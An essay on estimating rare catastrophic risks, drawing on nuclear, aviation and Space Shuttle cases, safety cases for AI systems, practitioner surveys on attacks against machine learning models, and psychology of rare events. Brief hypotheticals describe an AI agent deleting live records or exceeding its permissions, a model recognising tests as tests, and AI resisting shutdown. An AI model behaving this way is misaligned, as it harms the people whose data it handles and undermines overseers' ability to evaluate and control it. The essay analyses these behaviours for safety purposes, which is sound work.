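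That requirement is recent. In the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the agency acknowledged that its existing regulations allowed it to certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure combined with one other failure could cause a catastrophe. The criteria in those regulations dated from 1970. An advisory group finished its recommendations for consistent new criteria in 2010, and European regulators adopted them in 2020.

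### Predicted and observed nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineers use similar arithmetic in probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, follow each one through the safety systems that might stop it, and add up the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the reactor core. For example, a plant might lose outside power once in 20 years. If its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and operators fail to restore power in time on one in 50 of those occasions, this sequence damages the core once in a million years.

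That figure can be far too low if the failures share a cause. If a flood that occurs once in 10,000 years would cut off the outside power supply, disable the generators and prevent repairs, core damage is about 100 times as likely as the figure implies. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply, the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

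Engineers try to protect the public even if such an estimate is wrong. Under the principle of defence in depth, they place several barriers between the fuel and the outside world, including metal cladding, a steel reactor vessel and a containment building, and they prepare for each to fail. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment building held in most of the radioactive material. Fukushima's layers gave less protection because one event damaged several of them.

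Reactor cores have melted more often worldwide than risk assessments suggest. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, reports two estimates of the core-melt rate, one from a manufacturer for a new reactor called the EPR and an early one from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After Fukushima, Rose and Sweeting calculated the rate actually observed, and *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear accidents, gives a higher observed rate.

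| Source of the figure | Reactor-years per core melt |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's estimate for the EPR | 1.6 million |
| Typical risk assessments, according to *General Conclusions* | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| NRC assessment, 1975 | 20,000 |
| Observed, Rose and Sweeting | 3,704 |
| Observed, *General Conclusions* | About 1,300 |

The observed rates differ by a factor of almost three, probably because people disagree about which accidents and reactors to count. Rose and Sweeting had to use lists compiled by a newspaper and an energy researcher because the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't publish one. The rate also depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. Counting three treats the meltdowns as independent, although they had the same cause.

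*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) sets out the NRC's response to such comparisons. One NRC commissioner thought critics had oversimplified by comparing the assessments with a worldwide average, which is a reasonable point because that average combines very different reactors and regulators. American plants had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years by then, with one major core melt, at Three Mile Island. If the 1975 estimate had been right, the chance of at least one such melt in that time would still have been about 18%. The worldwide record is therefore strong evidence against applying that estimate everywhere, but weak evidence that it was wrong for American plants.

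Critics also complained that the assessments had not predicted the scenario at Fukushima. The commissioner thought they misunderstood the models, and Siu and colleagues stress that the NRC never bases a decision on the models alone. But the complaint matters for anyone who uses the total as a probability, because the total includes only the accident sequences that analysts listed.

The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* presents the industry's view that it has been very successful at avoiding meltdowns over more than 18,500 reactor-years. Expected losses also depend on how severe accidents are. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) found that accidents were becoming rarer but more severe, and estimated a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that the industry had learned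 from past accidents, depending on which list of accidents they used. At their estimated rate, 400 reactors would average about one core melt a decade but would have a one in three chance of going a decade without any, so a decade without a core melt would not show whether they or the industry are right.

### The Space Shuttle and the 737 MAX

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, reported that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% by the engineers' estimate and about one in a million by the managers'.

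On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case by a third of the depth that would have caused failure. NASA officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion, so it was a sign that something was wrong. The shuttle had flown 24 successful missions before Challenger was lost. By the rule of three, 24 successes are consistent with a failure risk as high as about 12% per flight, so they could not justify the managers' figure.

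NASA's managers inferred safety from a run of successful flights, which is the kind of mistake the habituation claim describes. They had not worked on machine learning benchmarks, so people can become complacent about disaster without that experience. The engineers knew about the same flights but judged the risk far more accurately, so success does not affect everyone's judgment in the same way. The managers were also under pressure to keep to a launch schedule.

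Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after false readings from one sensor caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was designed to do this when the sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The ban on relying on one component applies only to catastrophic failures, so this classification allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

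A fault tree could not have corrected the mistake in classifying MCAS failures on the Boeing 737 MAX, because engineers classify a failure's severity before they decide how rare it has to be. The FAA still considers it infeasible to quantify flight crew errors. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law instructing that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them, and the FAA's 2024 guidance follows that instruction. Better analysis would not have solved everything, since Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

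### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that analysts miss many accidents by looking only for broken components. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999 even though its legs and software both did what their designers specified. The legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software most likely registered this as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

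Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Her method starts with the losses that people want to prevent, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and asks how each control action could be unsafe. For an AI agent that manages a customer database, analysts would consider four possibilities:

- The agent does something harmful, such as deleting live records.
- It fails to do something necessary, such as making a backup.
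- It acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, such as deleting old records before the backup has finished.
- It stops too soon or continues for too long, such as leaving a transfer half complete.

They would then ask why an agent might do each of these while working normally. It might delete live records because it mistook them for a copy. The company could then remove the agent's permission to delete anything, which might work better than retraining it. This analysis can reveal hazards that a benchmark's designers never considered, but it produces no probability, so it cannot show whether the remaining risk is small enough.

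### Building a safety case for an AI system

A safety case can combine these methods. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual structure as claims, arguments and evidence. For model B, which wipes a customer's records about once in 10,000 inputs, a company might add a separate program that blocks deletion commands, then build this case:

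- Claim: the system wipes records no more than once in 10 million inputs.
- Argument: B issues a deletion command at most once in 5,000 inputs, the blocking program misses at most one command in 2,000, and the two failures are independent.
- Evidence: a test of 53,000 inputs in which B issued five deletion commands, a test in which the program blocked 6,000 out of 6,000, and an inspection of its code.

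If the case holds, B's expected loss falls from 1.005 to about 0.006 per input, below model A's 0.01. Reviewers would then look for defeaters, which are gaps that could make the argument fail even though the evidence is sound. For example, B might destroy records by overwriting them instead of deleting them. Benchmarks often lack this scrutiny. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 72 explicitly described such gaps.

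A safety case can also become paperwork that supports a decision people have already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed serious hazards. Khlaaf and West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reply that the search for defeaters has long addressed this kind of bias. The method does address it, but only if reviewers are willing to find defeaters.

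Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, want developers to use established safety engineering and accuse them of changing its meaning. Traditionally, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and a safety case then shows whether a system stays within that limit. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead described developers using a safety case to set the target. Khlaaf and West argue this lets technologists decide how many deaths are acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought technologists in a democracy should supply the numbers and leave the decision to others.

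Industry uses safety integrity levels to state how reliably a protective system must work. At level 2, the system may fail between 0.1% and 1% of the times it is needed, and at level 4, no more than 0.01%. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 1,000 benchmark questions could support level 2 at best, and only if the questions were independent and resembled real use.

Pai shows how engineers can connect a safety target to a neural network's accuracy. In his warning system for taxiing pilots, the network examines 12 pictures of each "No Entry" sign, and the system may miss no more than two signs in 10,000. Suppose the system warns the pilot if the network spots the sign in at least six pictures. If misses are independent, the network could miss the sign in 12% of pictures and the system would still meet the limit. But if one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in every picture,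 the system will miss at least five times as many signs as the limit allows, even if the network's accuracy on single pictures is the same.

### Systems without a fixed use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object that examining a model cannot establish its safety, because safety depends too much on context. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in software that detects fraudulent emails.

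Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft for particular conditions, not for every purpose. Khlaaf and West use this comparison to argue that tests of general ability provide little evidence of a model's safety in a specific job. A company that uses a model to answer billing questions can describe its users, the model's permissions and the harm an error would cause. A developer that releases a model for general use cannot do this for every customer, which is a strong objection to declaring the model safe for every purpose.

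Such a developer can make a narrower case. Lee and colleagues discuss templates for arguing that a model cannot cause a certain harm, such as a serious cyberattack. The context matters much less if the model lacks the ability. But the argument fails once a model acquires the ability, and the evidence comes from tests that the model may recognise as tests. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover what AI models can do only after training them, whereas traditional safety cases start from a specification.

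Aircraft engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because many similar pumps have already failed in known conditions. Machine learning developers lack such a history. A company that builds on another company's model may find that the supplier has changed it without notice, which makes earlier test results less relevant. Lee and colleagues propose updating the safety case as new results arrive. This would keep it current, but each new version of the model would still start with little operating history.

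Without a reliable failure rate, assessors often ask whether an AI system is at least as safe as whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues accept such comparisons but warn that nobody may ever have certified the existing system. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The comparison is most useful where people can count the harm directly, as with car crashes. It can mislead where one model replaces many people, because people usually make different mistakes, while copies of a model can all make the same mistake at once, which is another kind of common-cause failure.

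Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long worked on the safety of conventional software, accept that engineers cannot understand an AI model well enough to trust it in the usual way. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they recommend defence in depth, in which simpler, better-understood systems guard the model. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the guard has to perceive the world, since a guard that stops a car for pedestrians probably needs machine learning to detect them.

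## What surveys, interviews and audits of papers show about practitioners

NASA's engineers and managers gave numerical estimates of the same risk, and the shuttle's later record showed which group was closer. Researchers who study machine learning practitioners seldom have estimates or a record like these. Most have asked what practitioners know and do about one hazard, deliberate attacks on machine learning systems. Their results are relevant to the habituation claim because attackers look for failures that don't show up in an average score.

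### Early interviews and surveys about attacks

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five claimed working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

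The security staff were not consistently more alert than the developers. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already hardened against attack, perhaps because they expected large companies to have tested these toolkits. But one machine learning engineer asked, "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?"

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports on an online survey from 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened it, 94 finished, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. Although the survey briefly explained each of four kinds of attack, 24% of respondents had never heard of any of them. About 65% called the security of their models important or very important, but they knew hardly any more about it than the rest. People interested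 in security were probably more likely to finish the survey, so awareness among practitioners in general may have been lower.

Boenisch and colleagues also compared academics, who typically try to beat a benchmark, with people in industry, who typically have a fixed performance target to reach. They expected the two groups to differ, but average awareness was only slightly higher in industry. Respondents could belong to both groups. This overlap would blur any real difference, and it ruled out the usual statistical tests.

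Awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning, with a correlation of 0.36, so experience accounted for about 13% of the variation in awareness. If the work made people steadily less attentive to attacks, the correlation should have been negative. But the awareness score measured familiarity with attacks and defences. Someone can know what an attack is called and still underestimate how likely or harmful it is.

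*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Two multinationals refused to take part after internal risk assessments. Participants drew the steps of a machine learning project and then discussed where someone could attack it. Five did not mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers asked, and seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. Of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire, 13 listed performance among their company's goals for AI, while six listed security.

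The same people took ordinary computer security seriously. Thirteen of the 15 described conventional defences such as passwords and encryption. One participant worried that somebody could intercept the company's server passwords, but was not concerned about poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). Users could upload images to the company's service, but the participant reasoned that few had tried to abuse this so far. Working in machine learning had evidently not stopped this person from thinking about attackers, but they did not apply the same caution to the model.

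### When low concern is reasonable

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a larger survey, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners how likely an attack on their AI systems was in the next 12 months. About 17% rated the likelihood high or very high, and about 50% low or very low.

The second group may well have been right. About 17% of respondents said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but when the researchers asked for details, only five people (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself, and two of them doubted that it was intentional. Most of the other answers were vague or described ordinary security problems such as data breaches and botnets.

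Many respondents also had specific reasons for their lack of concern. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach the training data. This informal threat model can be wrong because it leaves out insiders. One respondent reported that a partner company's employees, who felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of the training data.

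Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack to check whether people would call just any threat relevant. Some expressed high concern about it, but respondents as a group rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, so the ratings contain some information about how people judge threats.

Respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them. Those with more general knowledge of machine learning were also more concerned about two of the attacks: adversarial examples, and attempts to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. These results count against the idea that expertise in machine learning reduces concern about attacks, although Grosse and colleagues leave open whether knowledge makes people worry or worry leads people to learn more.

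People at IT security companies were more concerned than other respondents about several of the attacks. That could reflect a security mindset, but it could also reflect a higher risk, because attackers have an obvious reason to target software that detects them. If the two groups face different risks, the difference in concern doesn't show that either group is misjudging its own.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem and a much smaller sample. It surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Concern about attacks on machine learning was significantly related to a background in security but not to one in machine learning. This fits the view that security work teaches people to look for attacks.

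But ten of the twelve participants had worked with machine learning, which left only two people for comparison. The two measures of security background had p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and the two measures of machine learning background had p-values of 0.056 and 0.101. One measure of machine learning background therefore only just missed the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance. With a sample of 12, this difference is too small to support a contrast between the two fields. The other half of the study tested whether hacking exercises interested students in the subject, so it does not show how students and professionals differ in judging the same risk.

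### Jobs and incentives

Practitioners can neglect a danger because nobody has made it their job. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 practitioners, mostly data scientists and data engineers, recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork. They understood how to test and monitor ordinary software, but almost none had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, or had considered doing so, and none monitored models for attacks afterwards.

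Mink and colleagues identify three main barriers to defending models against attacks. Employers, the law and courses almost never required practitioners to learn about attacks, so those who did mostly learned by chance. Practitioners also had no good way to assess whether their own systems were vulnerable. Finally, companies did not make clear who was responsible for defending a model, kept the machine learning and security teams apart, and gave practitioners few ready-to-use defences. Some of the people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed also considered attacks on models the responsibility of another team or the client.

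If these barriers are the main cause, practitioners might behave differently in another job without changing how they think about risk. Some evidence for this comes from studies of ordinary programming by Naiakshina and colleagues, which Boenisch and colleagues describe. Computer science students in these studies put working features before security, and used security measures significantly more only when the researchers explicitly asked for them. The students were writing software, not trying to improve a benchmark score, so people can put function before security without years of benchmark work. To separate misjudgment from incentives, researchers would have to give practitioners the time, the tools and an explicit instruction to look for rare failures, and then see what they still missed.

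### What research papers value and report

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) analysed 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences. The papers mostly promoted qualities such as performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty. Only 15% explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential for harm.

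This is strong evidence that influential papers seldom discussed harm, but the newest papers in the sample date from 2019, a year before NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began asking for statements about broader impact. A paper is also a poor record of its authors' private views. Researchers who worry about misuse may leave it out because reviewers don't expect it, and researchers who prove a mathematical result may see no harm to discuss.

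Navaie ran a pilot audit of ten alignment papers to check whether safety researchers report worst cases more often, as might be expected. Four of the papers were about training models on human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about how networks work internally, and one about robustness.

| Practice | Papers that met the criterion | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
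| Reported worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Cited independent verification of the main claim | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Discussed remaining risks or limitations in substance | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |

All four papers with worst-case results were about red-teaming or robustness, which study attacks on models. No paper in the sample cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Independent verification is therefore probably uncommon in alignment research, though the sample is too small to estimate how rare it is.

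Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so nobody can yet say whether a second reader would have agreed. A registered follow-up will cover at least 30 papers and use two coders. The pilot also has no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers. It shows that some researchers who work on preventing harm do not report worst cases. This could mean that they share the wider field's habits, but a paper that explains how part of a network works may have no worst-case result to report.

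### Expert views on catastrophic risk

Practitioners can ignore attacks on their company's image classifier and still worry that AI will cause a catastrophe, so researchers have to ask about the two separately. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their views and their familiarity with AI safety ideas. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned.

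This is consistent with the kind of misjudgment in which people fail to notice a hazard. But low concern may cause the unfamiliarity, because people who find a subject unconvincing have little reason to read about it. People can also recognise, without knowing the technical term, that a system might resist being switched off. Still, 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

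*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, from late 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

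These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that benchmark work leaves most researchers unable to imagine a catastrophe, but they don't show that the researchers judge the risk well. The true probability might be far higher or lower than 5%, and there is no record of comparable events to check the estimate against.

The figures may not express settled beliefs either. Grace and colleagues put several versions of the extinction question to different respondents. The median answer was 5% for extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment caused by future AI advances, but 10% when the question specified that the cause would be human inability to control advanced AI systems. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Respondents with firm, consistent estimates would not normally produce this result.

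Wording had an even larger effect on questions about timing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of every occupation being fully automated only by 2116. The questions differ, but the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not formed a consistent view. Only about 15% of the researchers approached took part, so the survey may also have missed many who would have answered differently.

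These doubts weaken arguments on both sides. If a researcher arrived at 10% while filling in the survey, the answer is poor evidence of a considered judgment about catastrophe. It also gives poor support to Bensinger's argument that researchers act inconsistently with their beliefs, because the researcher may not have held that belief before or after the survey. A survey team could check by asking the same people again some months later in different words, and by asking what they had done because of the risk.

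### What a direct test would need

A direct test would compare people who differ in how much they have worked with average-case benchmarks but are similar in education, seniority and willingness to take risks. It should include both engineers from other fields and machine learning researchers who specialise in attacks. If those specialists judged rare failures better than their colleagues, a general lack of skill in the field could not explain the difference. To separate the effect of the work from the effect of who chooses it, researchers would need to follow newcomers from the start of their training or randomly assign people to different kinds of practice.

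The outcome measure should be an estimate that someone can check. For example, each participant could study the test records of the same 50 systems and estimate how often each would fail in its next million uses. Some failures would be common and minor, others rare and severe. If benchmark practice has the claimed effect, participants with the most of it should estimate the common failures about as accurately as the others do but underestimate the rare ones. Underestimating both would suggest general overconfidence. Participants should also have the same incentive to be accurate, so that differences between their jobs don't affect their answers.

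None of these surveys and interview studies combines such a comparison with such an outcome.

| Study | Comparison relevant to benchmark practice | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | None | Knowledge, tools and priorities |
| Boenisch and colleagues | Industry and academia, years of experience | Familiarity with attacks and defences |
| Bieringer and colleagues | None | How people described threats |
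| Grosse and colleagues | Knowledge of machine learning and of attacks | Concern and expected likelihood of attack |
| Mink and colleagues | None | Barriers to using defences |
| Kakkad and colleagues | Security and machine learning backgrounds | Concern about attacks |
| Field | Familiarity with safety ideas | Opinions about AI risk |
| Grace and colleagues | None used to test habituation | Probabilities of long-term outcomes |

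Forecasting tournaments check some predictions about AI against events, but that alone does not isolate the effect of benchmark work. Grosse and colleagues came closest to measuring a usable outcome when they asked about attacks in the next 12 months, because respondents could have reported a year later whether one had happened. But the survey was anonymous, and people answered with levels such as "low" or "high", which can't be scored as precisely as percentages. A similar survey that asked for percentages and questioned the same people again a year later could show whether those with more benchmark experience underestimate the risk of attacks. It would need many more than 139 people if attacks are as uncommon as the replies suggest.

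## What psychology finds about learning rare risks from experience

Psychologists have not run that test on machine learning practitioners, but simpler experiments on how people learn about rare events bear on the premise that repeated feedback shapes judgment. Compared with people who read a gamble's odds, people who learn them by trying the gamble tend to choose as if rare outcomes mattered less. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

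### An experiment with two buttons

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the outcomes and odds on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons. Each click showed one random outcome from the gamble behind that button, and they could click as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point. In each group, 25 students faced each choice.

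| Option with the higher expected value | Alternative | Chose the first option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
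| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. The choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32 most resembles a safety decision, because accepting a small, certain loss avoids the risk of a rare, large one. Most students who read the odds took the certain loss, while most of those who sampled took the gamble.

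In two of the six problems, the students who sampled chose the option with the higher expected value more often than those who read the odds, apparently because the latter gave too much weight to an unlikely outcome of zero. The gap between the two groups' choices alone therefore doesn't show which group misjudged a risk.

Students typically stopped after about 15 clicks across both buttons, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its odds. This strongly affected what they chose. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who saw that loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

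### Small samples and what remains without them

Suppose someone draws 20 times from a gamble with a 5% chance of a loss. The chance of never seeing the loss is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

Another 38% of people would see it once, which matches the true rate, and 26% would see it more than once. Everyone's estimates would still average 5%, so a group that pooled its experience would get the odds about right. But people who act on their own samples will often treat the gamble as safe. A person would need 59 draws to have less than a 5% chance of never seeing the loss.

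People can also rely more on their recent draws, which makes the sample even smaller. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices, while the first half predicted 59%. Someone who made 20 draws but relied on the last ten would have a 60% chance of remembering no loss. Later studies differ on how common this effect is.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points on one measure and 13.4 on another, much smaller than in the original experiment. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a certain one. When both options were risky, it almost disappeared on the first measure and shrank on the second.

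Some researchers argued that sampling error explained the whole gap. Barron and Ursino (2013) recount the dispute in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Wulff and colleagues agree that sampling error is the largest cause. People typically drew about 20 times, and in 36% of trials they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. But in studies that reduced or removed sampling error, the gap still averaged 14.8 points. Those studies used different choices from the full set, so comparing the averages doesn't show how much of the gap sampling error explains. When Wulff and colleagues looked at trials in which a person's sample happened to match the true odds closely, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data.

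Part of the remainder may be reasonable. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, note that a sample leaves people less certain than the true odds do about which option is better. Two people who both put the chance at 5%, one from a sample and one from the true odds, may therefore have good reason to act differently.

Developers can collect more data or deliberately produce rare failures to correct people who underrate a failure only because they have not seen it. If people still underrate the failure after seeing it at its true frequency, developers may also need a rule that sets how much weight it gets.

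In these experiments, people usually sampled first and then made one choice. Barron and Erev's earlier design was closer to benchmark work because people chose repeatedly and saw the result each time. Their participants chose an 80% chance of $4 over a certain $3 in 63% of cases, compared with 20% in a study that described the same odds. This supports the premise that repeated feedback can shape choices, although a laboratory session is a poor model of a career. However, there is little sign that the gap grows with practice. Wulff and colleagues report in one analysis that it shrank in later problems, and elsewhere that the order of problems had no systematic effect.

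### When expert intuition deserves trust

Experience can produce excellent judgment. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions worked. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: the environment must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those clues.

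Some neonatal intensive care nurses could recognise a life-threatening infection before blood tests detected it, although they could not at first explain how. Stock pickers and long-term political forecasters have few or no reliable clues to learn from, so years of experience do little to improve their accuracy. They may still feel confident, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

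The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if it gives people accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if feedback is missing or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes Hogarth's example of a kind environment, in which a meteorologist soon finds out whether a forecast was right. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of a wicked one, in which an early twentieth-century physician often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

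In a later paper, Hogarth and two colleagues compared the setting where people learn something with the setting where they use it. The environment is kind when the two match closely. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, applies the idea to engineering and concludes that engineers "must build kind systems".

A benchmark is a "kind" environment for learning to predict scores, because the data and scoring rule stay fixed and researchers see the result of each attempt quickly. After hundreds of experiments, a researcher may have a good sense of which changes will raise accuracy, but those experiments give no feedback on catastrophe. They can even reward the wrong decision, such as choosing model B, which wipes records, over model A.

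### Overconfidence outside one's own field

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some of a professional's tasks but not others. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rainfall better than they predict hail. By the same reasoning, someone who is good at improving a model's accuracy may not be good at judging how likely the model is to cause a disaster.

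But fractionated expertise supports a weaker conclusion than the habituation claim. If practitioners have learned nothing about catastrophe from benchmarks, they should judge it about as well as other educated people do. The habituation claim is true only if their experience with benchmarks makes their judgment of catastrophe worse.

Kahneman was particularly interested in professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks but only delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones. Success at the short-term tasks can make them overconfident about the long-term ones. Klein had mostly studied people such as engineers and logistics specialists, who tend to refuse to judge matters outside their competence. He and Kahneman suggest that standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error teach such people where their expertise ends.

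Machine learning practitioners resemble both groups in Kahneman and Klein's account. Benchmarks give them standard methods and clear feedback, but a researcher who improves a score seldom bears the consequences if the model later harms someone. We therefore cannot tell from their account whether these practitioners are overconfident about catastrophe.

### How organisations get used to warning signs

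Organisations can become complacent about a danger even when they repeatedly see signs of it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. The records showed that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure, although Vaughan had begun the study because managers appeared to have broken the rules. After each flight, engineers worked out what had gone wrong with the booster seals and tried to fix it. The shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to treat the seal problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F, but they lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F.

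Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture combine to make departures from safety norms routine. Her book says that engineers and managers together found a way to carry on "as if nothing was wrong" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*). The engineers estimated the shuttle's risk fairly accurately, but her account suggests they were less clear-sighted than that estimate implies. According to a summary of the book by AHRQ (2005), a US government agency for healthcare research, people also minimised or explained away unwelcome test results.

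The students with the buttons underrated a rare loss largely because they had seen too little of it, whereas NASA had seen seal damage many times and grown used to it. A software company could make NASA's mistake with an AI agent that occasionally exceeds its permissions. If staff patch each case and no customer is harmed, they may stop treating the behaviour as a warning. More testing would not help much, because the company already has the evidence and is misreading it.

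Knowing about this process does not reliably prevent it. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book came out, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia because foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing. Vaughan served on the board that investigated the accident, and its findings were similar to those about Challenger.

### From short experiments to careers in machine learning

The evidence for the gap is much stronger than the evidence that it carries over from the laboratory to a career in machine learning. Hertwig and colleagues counted outcomes with a chance of 20% or less as rare, and the largest possible loss in their experiment was 64 cents. Wulff and colleagues found that the gap grew as outcomes became rarer, but only when one of the options was certain. We can't infer from these results how people treat a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster.

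Practitioners also see far more cases than the students did. Someone who reads 100 model outputs on each of 250 working days sees 25,000 a year. That person has about a 92% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure within a year, but only a 22% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure in ten years. Long experience can therefore correct sampling error for failures like model B's but not for those that are much rarer, and someone who looks only at average scores may notice neither kind.

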